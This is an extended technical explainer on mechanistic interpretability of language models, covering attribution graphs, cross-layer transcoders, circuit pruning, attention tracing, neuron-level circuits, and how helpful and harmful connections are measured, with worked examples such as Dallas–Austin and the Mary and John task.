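The first term penalises inaccurate estimates. The second penalises active features in proportion to λ, which keeps their number small. W_dec,i is all of feature i's output vectors joined into one vector.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For the 18-layer model, the figures were 10 million features, 88 active and 11.5%.

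A cross-layer transcoder makes the graph shorter because its features can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another, and with a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph needs a new feature each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features in layer 1.

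### A substitute model for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues build a "replacement model" by substituting the transcoder's estimates for every MLP output. The best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers process them.

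To study one prompt, they therefore build a version that matches the original exactly on that prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder.
3. At each layer and token position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's estimate, as a fixed error term.
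4. Keep the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed at their recorded values.

The error terms guarantee that the outputs match, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a straight line that touches a curve at one point but may diverge from it quickly on either side.

Holding attention and rescaling fixed makes every direct path between two features linear. Each edge's weight is then a single number, computed without the gradient approximations that can make attribution patching inaccurate.

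### Edges, error nodes and pruning

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is the source's activation multiplied by a weight:

edge(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

The weight w sums all the linear routes from s to t, through the residual stream and attention heads, that don't pass through another feature. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.4 to a "say Austin" feature, which makes the model more likely to output "Austin". The edge is then 5 × 0.4 = +2.0. If the target's other edges are +1.5 and −0.5, its total input is 3.0, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. A negative edge means that the source lowers the target's activation. This differs from a negative effect score, which means that a connection makes the answer worse.

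Multiplying by the activation removes inactive features from the graph, along with many "interference" weights between features that are never active together. But researchers sometimes need to explain why a feature was inactive. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, so explaining an invented answer may require knowing why the "can't answer" features were off. The graph leaves them out unless someone adds them by hand.

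Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the output logits and the error terms. An error node has no label, and it has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to it stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features behind Haiku's refusal.

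Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, the method takes the absolute value of each edge and divides it by the total entering the same target. This gives a matrix A of shares. If "Dallas" provides 50% of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" provides 40% of the input to "say Austin", the two-step path counts for 20%. Adding up paths of every length gives each node's total influence on every other:

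B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one prompt about an acronym, the default left 55 nodes, and raising the node threshold from 80% to 95% left 236. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

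The last step is to group features by hand into "supernodes". In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the three become one box. Grouping is necessary partly because learned features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They tried several automatic ways of grouping features, but none produced all the groups they needed.

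### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

After grouping, the graph had two main paths:

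- "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin"
- "capital" → "say a capital" → "say Austin"

Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku does reason in two steps here, alongside a shortcut that bypasses the intermediate step.

These arrows describe the substitute model. To test whether they also describe Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues first grouped and labelled the features, then changed the activations of whole groups in Haiku itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" almost unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku's answers were no longer capitals.

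They then asked the same question about Oakland and found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones on the Dallas prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though some that were not US states needed stronger activation.

These results are not equally informative. The experiments hold attention fixed and set the MLP outputs in advance up to a chosen layer, so a direct effect, such as the drop in "Texas" after suppressing "Dallas", is "nearly forced" to match the graph, as Ameisen and colleagues put it. The indirect effects could have contradicted the graph. If the graph shows that A excites B and B excites C, the useful test is how changing A affects C and the answer. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the effect on the answer. The researchers also had some freedom in how they ran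 these tests. They often chose the layer that gave the largest effect, and they pushed features to negative values when setting them to zero did too little.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the method more systematically on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they suppressed each feature in the graph in turn and measured the change in later features. The graph's influence scores matched the ranking of these changes fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. The researchers also made the same disturbance in the original and substitute models and compared how it spread. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two changes was about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for effects on the next layer than for effects on distant layers.

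Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they say that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. They also describe their diagrams as subjective simplifications of the full graphs. The Dallas diagram is good evidence that Haiku can reason through an intermediate step, but it can't show how often Haiku does so.

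### Why suppressing an answer is a weak test

If a group of features represents Texas, suppressing it should make "Austin" less likely, but any large disturbance might do the same. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) measures how much this matters, using Gemma-2-2B and a public cross-layer transcoder.

They first automated the grouping. For the Dallas prompt, they had a language model write related sentences, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". They recorded where each feature was most active in these sentences and used fixed rules to give it a role and a name. A feature that is always most active on "Texas" becomes part of the "Texas" group, and one that is active just before "capital" becomes part of "say capital".

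They then tried to change the model's answer from one entity to another by suppressing the first entity's features and amplifying the second's. For comparison, they repeated this with random features from outside the labelled groups, matched in number and distribution across layers. In three of the four subject areas they tested, intervening on the random features suppressed the original answer more than intervening on the labelled ones did.

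The two kinds of features differed sharply in whether they produced the intended new answer:

| Subject | Swaps tested | Successful with labelled features | Successful with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

For each swap, Birardi and Paulo searched over intervention strengths and combinations of groups, so the success rates are for the best settings. They ran a similar search for the random features, so the search alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Attention could also change during these interventions, so the results were not forced by the method, unlike some of the direct effects in Haiku.

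Human-made groups were available only for the Dallas graph. Using them to change other states' capitals to "Austin" worked for 38 of 49 states, compared with 40 for the automatic groups and none for the random features. In the Haiku example, the answer "Sacramento" is therefore much better evidence than the loss of "Austin". The selective effects on other groups are also some evidence, since a general disturbance would be less likely to weaken "Texas" without also weakening "say a capital".

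### Explaining where a head attends

Freezing attention is a major limitation because the graph shows what information a head moved from one word to another, but not why the head attended to the first word. In the Mary and John sentence, the graph could show a "Mary" feature promoting the answer "Mary". Like the graphs in *Information Flow Routes*, though, it would not show how the S-inhibition heads influence where the name-mover heads attend.

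Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in Haiku, which completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, which adds little to what a reader could guess. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War has an edge from the letter B to the answer B, but doesn't show how the model identified B as the right answer.

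Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap. Before the softmax, an attention score depends on the product of two residual-stream vectors, one at each position. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (fᵢ · W_QK fⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Feature i is at the position that attends, and feature j is at the position it attends to. The vectors fᵢ and fⱼ are their directions, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. A large positive term means that this pair of features increases the head's attention to feature j's position.

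Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each attention head contributes to each edge. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with that distance. They avoid this problem by using sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer, but edges that pass through an MLP are then no longer linear.

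For the Aunt Sally prompt, they found that the important heads respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. They tested this by removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the calculation of attention scores in those heads. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads had been compensating.

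In the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to "correct answer" features on the right option. But the method explains each attention score separately. Softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores at all positions, so a full explanation would also need to cover why the head did not attend elsewhere. Researchers have to look for that by hand.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits* explains attention without a substitute model or a corrupted prompt. Its method, ACC++, uses singular value decomposition to split a head's combined query and key matrix into separate channels. A "signal" is what one earlier component writes into one channel. ACC++ removes the most important signals one by one until the head's attention to the chosen word falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the graph, and the method repeats the process for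 the heads that sent them.

On the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, the trace shows an MLP in layer 17 adding information to the final word, "is", that makes head 18.5 attend to a place, in this case "Dallas". The head then moves "Austin" from there to the final word. Unlike the Haiku diagram, the trace identifies specific heads. But ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. If an MLP turned "Texas" into "Austin" at the word "Dallas", the trace would omit that step.

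*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports traces averaging 85 nodes and 154 edges for GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. The printed figures simplify these traces, which readers can browse in an interactive viewer. A language model writes a label for each signal, and a check tests whether the label fits the signal's strongest examples better than it fits random text. Labels passed for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma-2-2B, so a figure with a clear phrase on every edge makes the full graph look easier to interpret than it is.

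### Neurons as nodes, and automatic labels

Learning features takes a lot of computation, and the features reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 processor. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* whether the model's own neurons would work as well.

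Arora and colleagues traced circuits of MLP neurons for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had often used an MLP's final output, which mixes its neurons together. Using the neurons' activations before that mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also scored neurons with relevance patching instead of integrated gradients. About 200 neurons then reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb almost perfectly, and replacing those neurons' activations with their averages removed the preference. The neuron circuits performed about as well as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features, without reconstruction errors.

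Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons did much worse than transcoders on all their measures. But they chose neurons by how active they were, while Arora and colleagues chose them by their estimated effect on the output. The two results are compatible because a highly active neuron may have little to do with the answer, and a graph should include the neurons that affect it.

On the Dallas question, the neuron method found 257 important neurons in a version of Llama trained to follow instructions. Arora and colleagues chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Changing one "say a capital" neuron was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions. The groups closely match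 those in Haiku, even though the model and the kind of node are different. But the researchers knew the Haiku diagram when they chose the 23 neurons, and their own diagram omits the other 234.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) extends neuron graphs by searching for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours. A group that appears in many tasks would be easier to interpret than a different set of neurons for each prompt.

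Sorting and labelling hundreds of neurons by hand is slow, so *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps. For each neuron, ADAG calculates which words in the prompt activated it and which possible answers it makes more or less likely. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, so two neurons that respond to the same word but have opposite effects on the answer end up in different groups. A language model then describes each group, and ADAG scores the description by how accurately a second language model can use it to predict the group's behaviour.

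The researchers compared ADAG's descriptions with an expert's for eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. For descriptions of what activates a group, the average correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.77 for ADAG and 0.78 for the expert. For descriptions of how a group affects the answer, it was 0.81 for ADAG and 0.65 for the expert. ADAG had an advantage because it could use the best of 20 attempts at each description.

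ADAG's full graph for the Dallas question included groups that promote the answer and groups that suppress it. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group that suppresses southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Most groups had little effect when switched off alone.

ADAG was also useful on a less familiar problem, a known prompt in which a hurried user complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice and asks which of five leftover pills to take. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off a group of 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised this to 88%, and doubling the activations of a group that responds to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%. Switching off the "pills" group also increased the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, so some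 of its effect may come from general damage to the model.

Switching off a third group eliminated all harmful answers. The researchers think this group handles instruction-following in general, not harmful advice specifically. As in Birardi and Paulo's experiments, the disappearance of an answer is weak evidence of what a group represents.

### A step that disappears

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce a model's internal values perfectly and still give the wrong account of how the model computes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a tiny network whose method is known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The network computes:

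(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If they are the same, both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer combines the results:

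i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both pairs differ, the sum of the first four neurons is 2 and i is 1. Otherwise i is 0. The network therefore has to compare each pair before it can combine the two results.

With a strong enough penalty on active features, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the output of both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four responded to matching pairs. These features wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph based on them has arrows from the inputs to the answer but none from the comparisons to the answer. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

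The training penalty encourages a transcoder to give an early feature more to write instead of activating another feature later, even when the model itself computes the result later. Suppose the transcoder has to write one vector of length 1 into each of two layers. Two separate features, each with an activation of 1, have output lengths that add up to 2. One feature that writes both vectors has a joined output vector of length √2, or about 1.4, so the penalty is lower.

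This is harder to show in language models, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders trained on the same data had active features spread fairly evenly across layers. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B made with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the direct contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers. With separate transcoders, it built up steadily over all the layers.

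The two kinds of transcoder also led to different explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Separate transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 without them. Suppressing the features changed "sell" to "selling", which suggests that Gemma combines ordinary grammar with some memorised text. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its graph looked like pure memorisation. However, the true circuit is unknown, so the separate transcoders could be the ones that are wrong.

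One reader of an early write-up wanted to see the toy transcoder fail on new inputs, such as numbers other than +1 and −1, because they thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar cases. The researchers liked the proposed test but disagreed that only wrong predictions matter, since two methods of multiplication can be different even if they give the same answer for every pair of numbers. Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the toy function, and that the licence example might only show that the transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers replied that the graph is meant to show how the original model works, and that the penalty encourages the transcoder to miss middle-layer features. A third reader had tried a version of the researchers' proposed remedy, which penalises a feature's output to each layer separately,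 on a Qwen 3 model. It made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

In the toy example, the transcoder's graph leads to a wrong prediction even on familiar inputs. The graph shows that the answer doesn't depend on the first layer's comparisons, so blocking them from reaching the second layer should do no harm. But when they are blocked in the real network, it can no longer produce the right answer. Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma supports the same conclusion, though less strongly.

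Ameisen and colleagues had anticipated the problem. In the Copenhagen example, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer graph did not show this. Because the bias is towards showing too few steps, it casts little doubt on the "Texas" step in Haiku, which the graph included and the swap to "Sacramento" supported. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is less certain, since it may be either a memorised link or a longer computation that the transcoder compressed into one feature.

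## What makes a connection helpful or harmful

A minus sign on an arrow can mean three things. In an attribution graph, it means one feature lowers the activity of the next. In a graph of effect scores, it means the connection makes the model worse at the task. In research on a model's weights, it can mean a weight raises the training loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token of ordinary text. The same connection can be negative on one measure and positive on another.

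| Measure | Positive value | Negative value |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the next node | the source raises the target's activity | the source lowers the target's activity |
| Effect score | the model does worse on the task without the connection | the model does better on the task without it |
| Helpfulness for training | the loss on ordinary text is higher without the connection | the loss is lower without it |

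### Suppression that helps

The S-inhibition heads have a negative influence and a positive effect score. When Wang and colleagues corrupted the signals that these heads send to the name-movers' queries, the name-movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", and the logit difference fell. The S-inhibition heads therefore help the model answer correctly by suppressing the name-movers' attention to the first "John".

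The sign of a route's effect is the product of the signs of its steps. The S-inhibition heads lower attention to "John", and attention to "John" lowers the logit difference, so these heads raise the logit difference. The red arrow from the first "John" to the final "to" has a negative effect score. It probably comes from a name-mover head that raises the score of "John", the wrong name, and so lowers the logit difference.

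Most components act through several routes, and one route may help while another harms. The duplicate-token heads write at the second "John", where the S-inhibition heads read, and this affects both the values and the keys of the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues found that the duplicate-token heads helped through the values but appeared to have the opposite effect through the keys. A graph with separate inputs for values and keys would show a green edge and a red edge between the same heads, while a graph that merges the inputs would show only the net effect.

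### The negative name-mover heads

The best-known harmful edges in the Mary and John example run from heads 10.7 and 11.10 to the logits. Wang and colleagues found them in the same search that identified the name-movers. They used path patching to corrupt each head's direct route to the logits. The logit difference fell sharply when they corrupted the signal from name-movers 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0, and rose sharply when they corrupted the signal from 10.7 or 11.10.

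Wang and colleagues simulated what each head would write if it attended only to a single name. They multiplied the residual stream at the name's position by the head's value and output matrices, then by the unembedding matrix, and counted how often the name was among the five tokens with the highest scores. This happened more than 95% of the time for the three name-movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative heads, they reversed the sign of the matrices first, and the name was then in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. So when a negative head attends to "Mary", "Mary" is almost always one of the five tokens whose scores it lowers most.

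It seems odd that training would produce a head that opposes the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads let the model hedge. The training loss for a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a confident mistake is very costly. Suppose that sentences like this one continue with the expected name 90% of the time and with the other name 10% of the time. The average loss for a model that gives the expected name a probability of 97%, and for one that gives it 90%, is:

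0.9 × (−ln 0.97) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.03) = 0.38

0.9 × (−ln 0.90) + 0.1 × (−ln 0.10) = 0.33

A head that reduces the model's confidence in the expected name from 97% to 90% lowers the training loss, although it also cuts the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.2. The IOI task always counts the expected name as correct, so hedging can only look harmful on that task.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a detailed study of one negative head in GPT-2 small, describes a more specific mechanism in which a head lowers the scores of words in the prompt that earlier components predict too strongly. This improves the model's calibration, or how closely its probabilities match how often it is right.

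The Mary and John circuit fits this description. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 have already raised the score of "Mary" by the time the model reaches layer 10, and the negative heads then attend to "Mary" and lower it. Copy suppression would also explain why, when Wang and colleagues removed the three name-mover heads, both negative heads became less harmful and the direct effect of 10.7 became positive. A head that always lowered "Mary" by a fixed amount wouldn't react this way, but a head that responds to an overconfident prediction might, because that prediction has gone. Wang and colleagues left the cause open, but whatever it is, the edge from 10.7 to the logits is red in the intact model and green once the three name-movers are removed.

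### Why automatic searches lose harmful edges

ACDC, the search that deletes edges one at a time, removes an edge for good if doing so costs less than a threshold τ. If the logit difference is the measure of cost, the rule is:

logit difference before deletion − logit difference after deletion < τ

Suppose deleting the edge from head 10.7 to the logits raises the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.9. The drop in logit difference is then −0.4, which is below any positive threshold, so ACDC deletes the edge. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC never recovered the negative name-movers with this metric at any threshold. Searching for a high logit difference also produced some small circuits that scored above 15, although the full model scored only 4.11 on their prompts.

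KL divergence avoids part of the problem because it measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the model's. A circuit that is too sure of "Mary" is wrong by this measure, as is one that isn't sure enough. But the two errors don't cost the same. If "Mary" and "John" were the only possible answers and the model's logit difference were 3.5, the KL divergence after a change of one point would be:

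| Deleted edge | New logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| helpful, effect score +1 | 2.5 | 0.020 |
| harmful, effect score −1 | 4.5 | 0.011 |

Removing the harmful edge has about half the effect of removing the helpful one, because the probability of "Mary" is already 97% and can't rise much further. A threshold between the two values would keep the helpful edge and delete the harmful one.

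Conmy and colleagues' main graph for the IOI task used a threshold of 0.0575. Its nine heads all belong to the manual circuit, but they include neither of the negative name-movers. ACDC recovered those only when Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.00398, which produced a graph with 443 of the model's 32,923 edges and many heads outside the manual circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. They count these heads as extraneous, though they also warn that manual circuits probably miss some important edges. The graph that shows the harmful heads is therefore too large to take in at a glance.

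Even KL divergence only partly protects harmful edges from deletion, because ACDC compares each deletion with the current circuit, which has already lost other edges. Once the circuit's logit difference has dropped below the model's, deleting a harmful edge raises it again, so the divergence falls and ACDC deletes the edge. Conmy and colleagues describe the same problem with a rule meant to match the model's logit difference. Under that rule, ACDC keeps or discards a component depending on whether the circuit's logit difference is below or above the model's at that moment. In one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference moved between 1.5 and 5.0.

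A simpler remedy would be to delete an edge only if removing it changes the logit difference very little in either direction. Conmy and colleagues also tried this, but on the IOI task it did much worse than KL divergence, and worse even than the rule that favours a high logit difference.

A circuit's score can therefore be suspiciously good. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, compared circuits for the IOI task that all chose the right name on 93–96% of prompts:

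| Method | Logit difference | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Edge pruning | 3.62 | 0.17 |
| Haider and colleagues' node pruning | 5.01 | 0.47 |
| DiscoGP, which prunes edges and weights together | 8.75 | 6.69 |

The circuit with the highest logit difference matched the model worst by far. A logit difference well above the full model's suggests that a circuit has lost something that normally reduces it, though this doesn't prove that DiscoGP deleted the negative name-movers in particular.

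### The same heads on a different task

Negative heads also occur outside the IOI task. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for them in three Pythia models that had to infer a rule from examples. A prompt showed four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. For example, the label might be A when the digits add up to more than 7. Wang first selected heads whose output depended on the example labels. These are candidates for function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate.

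Wang then used pairs of prompts with the same question but different rules to measure whether each head directly supported the right label (a "writer") or opposed it (a "canceller"). On 500 new prompts, zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type. Zeroing the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points.

The models chose the right one of two labels only 55–61% of the time to begin with, so the result may not carry over to tasks that a model does well. The gains were also less consistent when Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their averages instead of zeros, with changes in accuracy ranging from −0.2 to +7.4 points.

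More importantly, a head that acts as a canceller on one task can support the right answer on another. Wang zeroed the cancellers that Pythia-410M used for one type of rule while the model was giving antonyms. The logit of the right antonym fell by 1.56, so those heads had been supporting it. When the task was to name a country's capital, zeroing cancellers raised the right answer's logit by 0.14 or 0.23, depending on the type of rule they came from. A red edge in one graph is therefore no reason to expect a red edge in another.

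Antonyms and number rules involve different words as well as different tasks. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) removed the difference in words by giving models the same facts with different instructions. Each prompt stated whether there was a link from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. One instruction asked whether both links in the path from A through B to C were present, and the other asked about the direct link from A to C.

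They measured influence and importance separately. For influence, they pushed an earlier head's output up and down by two units along a chosen direction, where one unit is the standard deviation of its normal variation, and recorded the response of a later component:

influence = (response to +2 units − response to −2 units) / 4

A component's importance is how much the right answer's lead drops when the component's output is replaced with its average. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, one head's influence on a later head was −0.0145 under the path instruction and +0.0010 under the direct-link instruction. The sign changed, but the second value is so close to zero that the connection had almost disappeared. The same head's influence on another head more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238.

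In four other models, the pattern of influence changed more between the two tasks than the pattern of importance did. This result depends heavily on one late point in the residual stream, which dominated the importance scores. Among the attention heads alone, influence changed more in two models and importance changed more in the other two. The study is therefore better evidence that influence varies with the task than that it varies more than importance.

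Mohapatra and Bassett also changed the task without changing the prompt. They calculated the average difference between the internal states produced by two instructions with questions about different facts. Adding this difference early in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B made both models answer the other question instead of the one in the prompt, on all 512 prompts where the answers differed. Two later heads that they followed then responded mainly to the newly relevant fact. The contribution of these heads therefore depends on the model's internal representation of its task, which the written instruction normally sets.

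Whether a connection helps can also depend on the content of the prompt. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked models about one picture while also showing them irrelevant ones. With five irrelevant pictures added, Qwen2.5-VL failed 2,323 questions that it had answered correctly with the relevant picture alone. Huynh and colleagues blocked different connections in layers 9 to 17 and counted how many of these errors each intervention repaired, and how many answers it spoiled among 4,118 questions that the model had got right both with and without the extra pictures.

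| Blocked connection | Errors repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| irrelevant pictures → all text | 47% | 5% |
| irrelevant pictures → final token only | 3% | 2% |
| all earlier tokens → pictures, including links between pictures | 10% | 57% |

The arrow from the irrelevant pictures to the text is red. Almost none of the harm travels directly to the final token, which fits the earlier finding that visual information often reaches the answer through the question. An arrow from the relevant picture to the same text should be green on many questions, because the answer depends on that picture. If the next question were about a different picture, the colours would swap, so blocking the red arrow is a practical repair only if someone already knows which pictures are irrelevant.

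### Harmful weights that training leaves in place

The negative name-movers are harmful on the IOI task but may be useful on ordinary text. Other harmful connections seem to have no such use. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which is small enough to test individual connections against the training loss. It uses a transcoder to split the model's MLP into features and calculates the virtual weights, about 331 million in total, that directly link tokens, positions, features and logits.

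Training can't set these weights independently, because they share the same matrices and all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. Strengthening a useful connection may therefore also strengthen a useless one. Turner and colleagues call a connection between interpretable components an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

They gave each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

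effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

Here *a* is the vector of amounts the weight adds to each logit, and Varₚ is the variance of those amounts, weighted by the model's probabilities *p*. The result approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. A weight that adds the same amount to every logit scores zero, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

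Helpfulness has a sign:

helpfulness = average loss without the weight − average loss with it

For a weight that adds an amount c to the logit of one token, which the model gives a probability p, removing the weight changes the loss by:

ln[1 − p(1 − e⁻ᶜ)] + c, if that token comes next

ln[1 − p(1 − e⁻ᶜ)], if another token comes next

When c is positive, the logarithm is negative, because removing the weight frees some probability for other tokens. The weight is helpful only if its token comes next often enough for the added c to outweigh the negative logarithm.

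In the main example, the model is given most of "ACETYLCHOLINE" and has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest weight that runs directly from "IN" to the logits goes to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the added c never applies and the weight can only be harmful.

The "utions" weight does very little harm, though, because other paths keep the probability of "utions" low. By the formula above, a weight that adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 10% raises the loss by about 0.09 whenever the token doesn't come next. If the probability is 0.01%, the loss rises by about 0.00009. The "utions" weight was roughly a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and both are sensible continuations. In a graph of the largest weights,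 the thickest arrow would have shown the "utions" connection, which has almost no effect.

The tiny model also has helpful suppression, like that of the S-inhibition heads. One feature is active on line breaks in certain blocks of computer code. It receives similar amounts of input through attention on line breaks and on other whitespace, such as indentation. Strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep the feature inactive on those tokens, and these weights are among its most helpful inputs.

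Turner and colleagues measured the average helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens of text. The average was positive for 47.6% of them. About 13% had no effect, which leaves around 40% with a negative average, though many averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. The helpful weights' scores added up to about 13 times the total for the harmful ones.

A separate sample of 1,111 weights covered the full range of effectiveness. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle of the range, but the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This would be expected from training, because correcting a harmful weight improves the model much more when the weight has a large effect than when it has a tiny one. Removing the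 least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38.

These results suggest that faint red arrows are often interference, while a strong red arrow needs another explanation, such as hedging or a head that is useful on other tasks. But the results come from a one-layer model, and repeating the measurements on a large model would take too much compute. They also concern the loss on ordinary text, and a component can do a lot of harm on a narrow task without raising that loss much.

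### Opposed effects behind a small average

The opposing effects of the writers and cancellers can cancel almost completely. In Pythia-410M, on one type of rule, zeroing the writers lowered the right label's lead by 0.25, and zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Zeroing both groups together barely changed it. A graph that treated these 14 heads as one node would therefore show almost no effect on the answer.

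Averaging a weight's helpfulness over text hides how much it varies. Turner and colleagues split their data into batches of 16,384 tokens and measured the helpfulness of individual weights in each batch. Most weights helped in some batches and did harm in others, including weights whose overall average was clearly positive. They needed a lot of text partly because the average was small compared with this variation.

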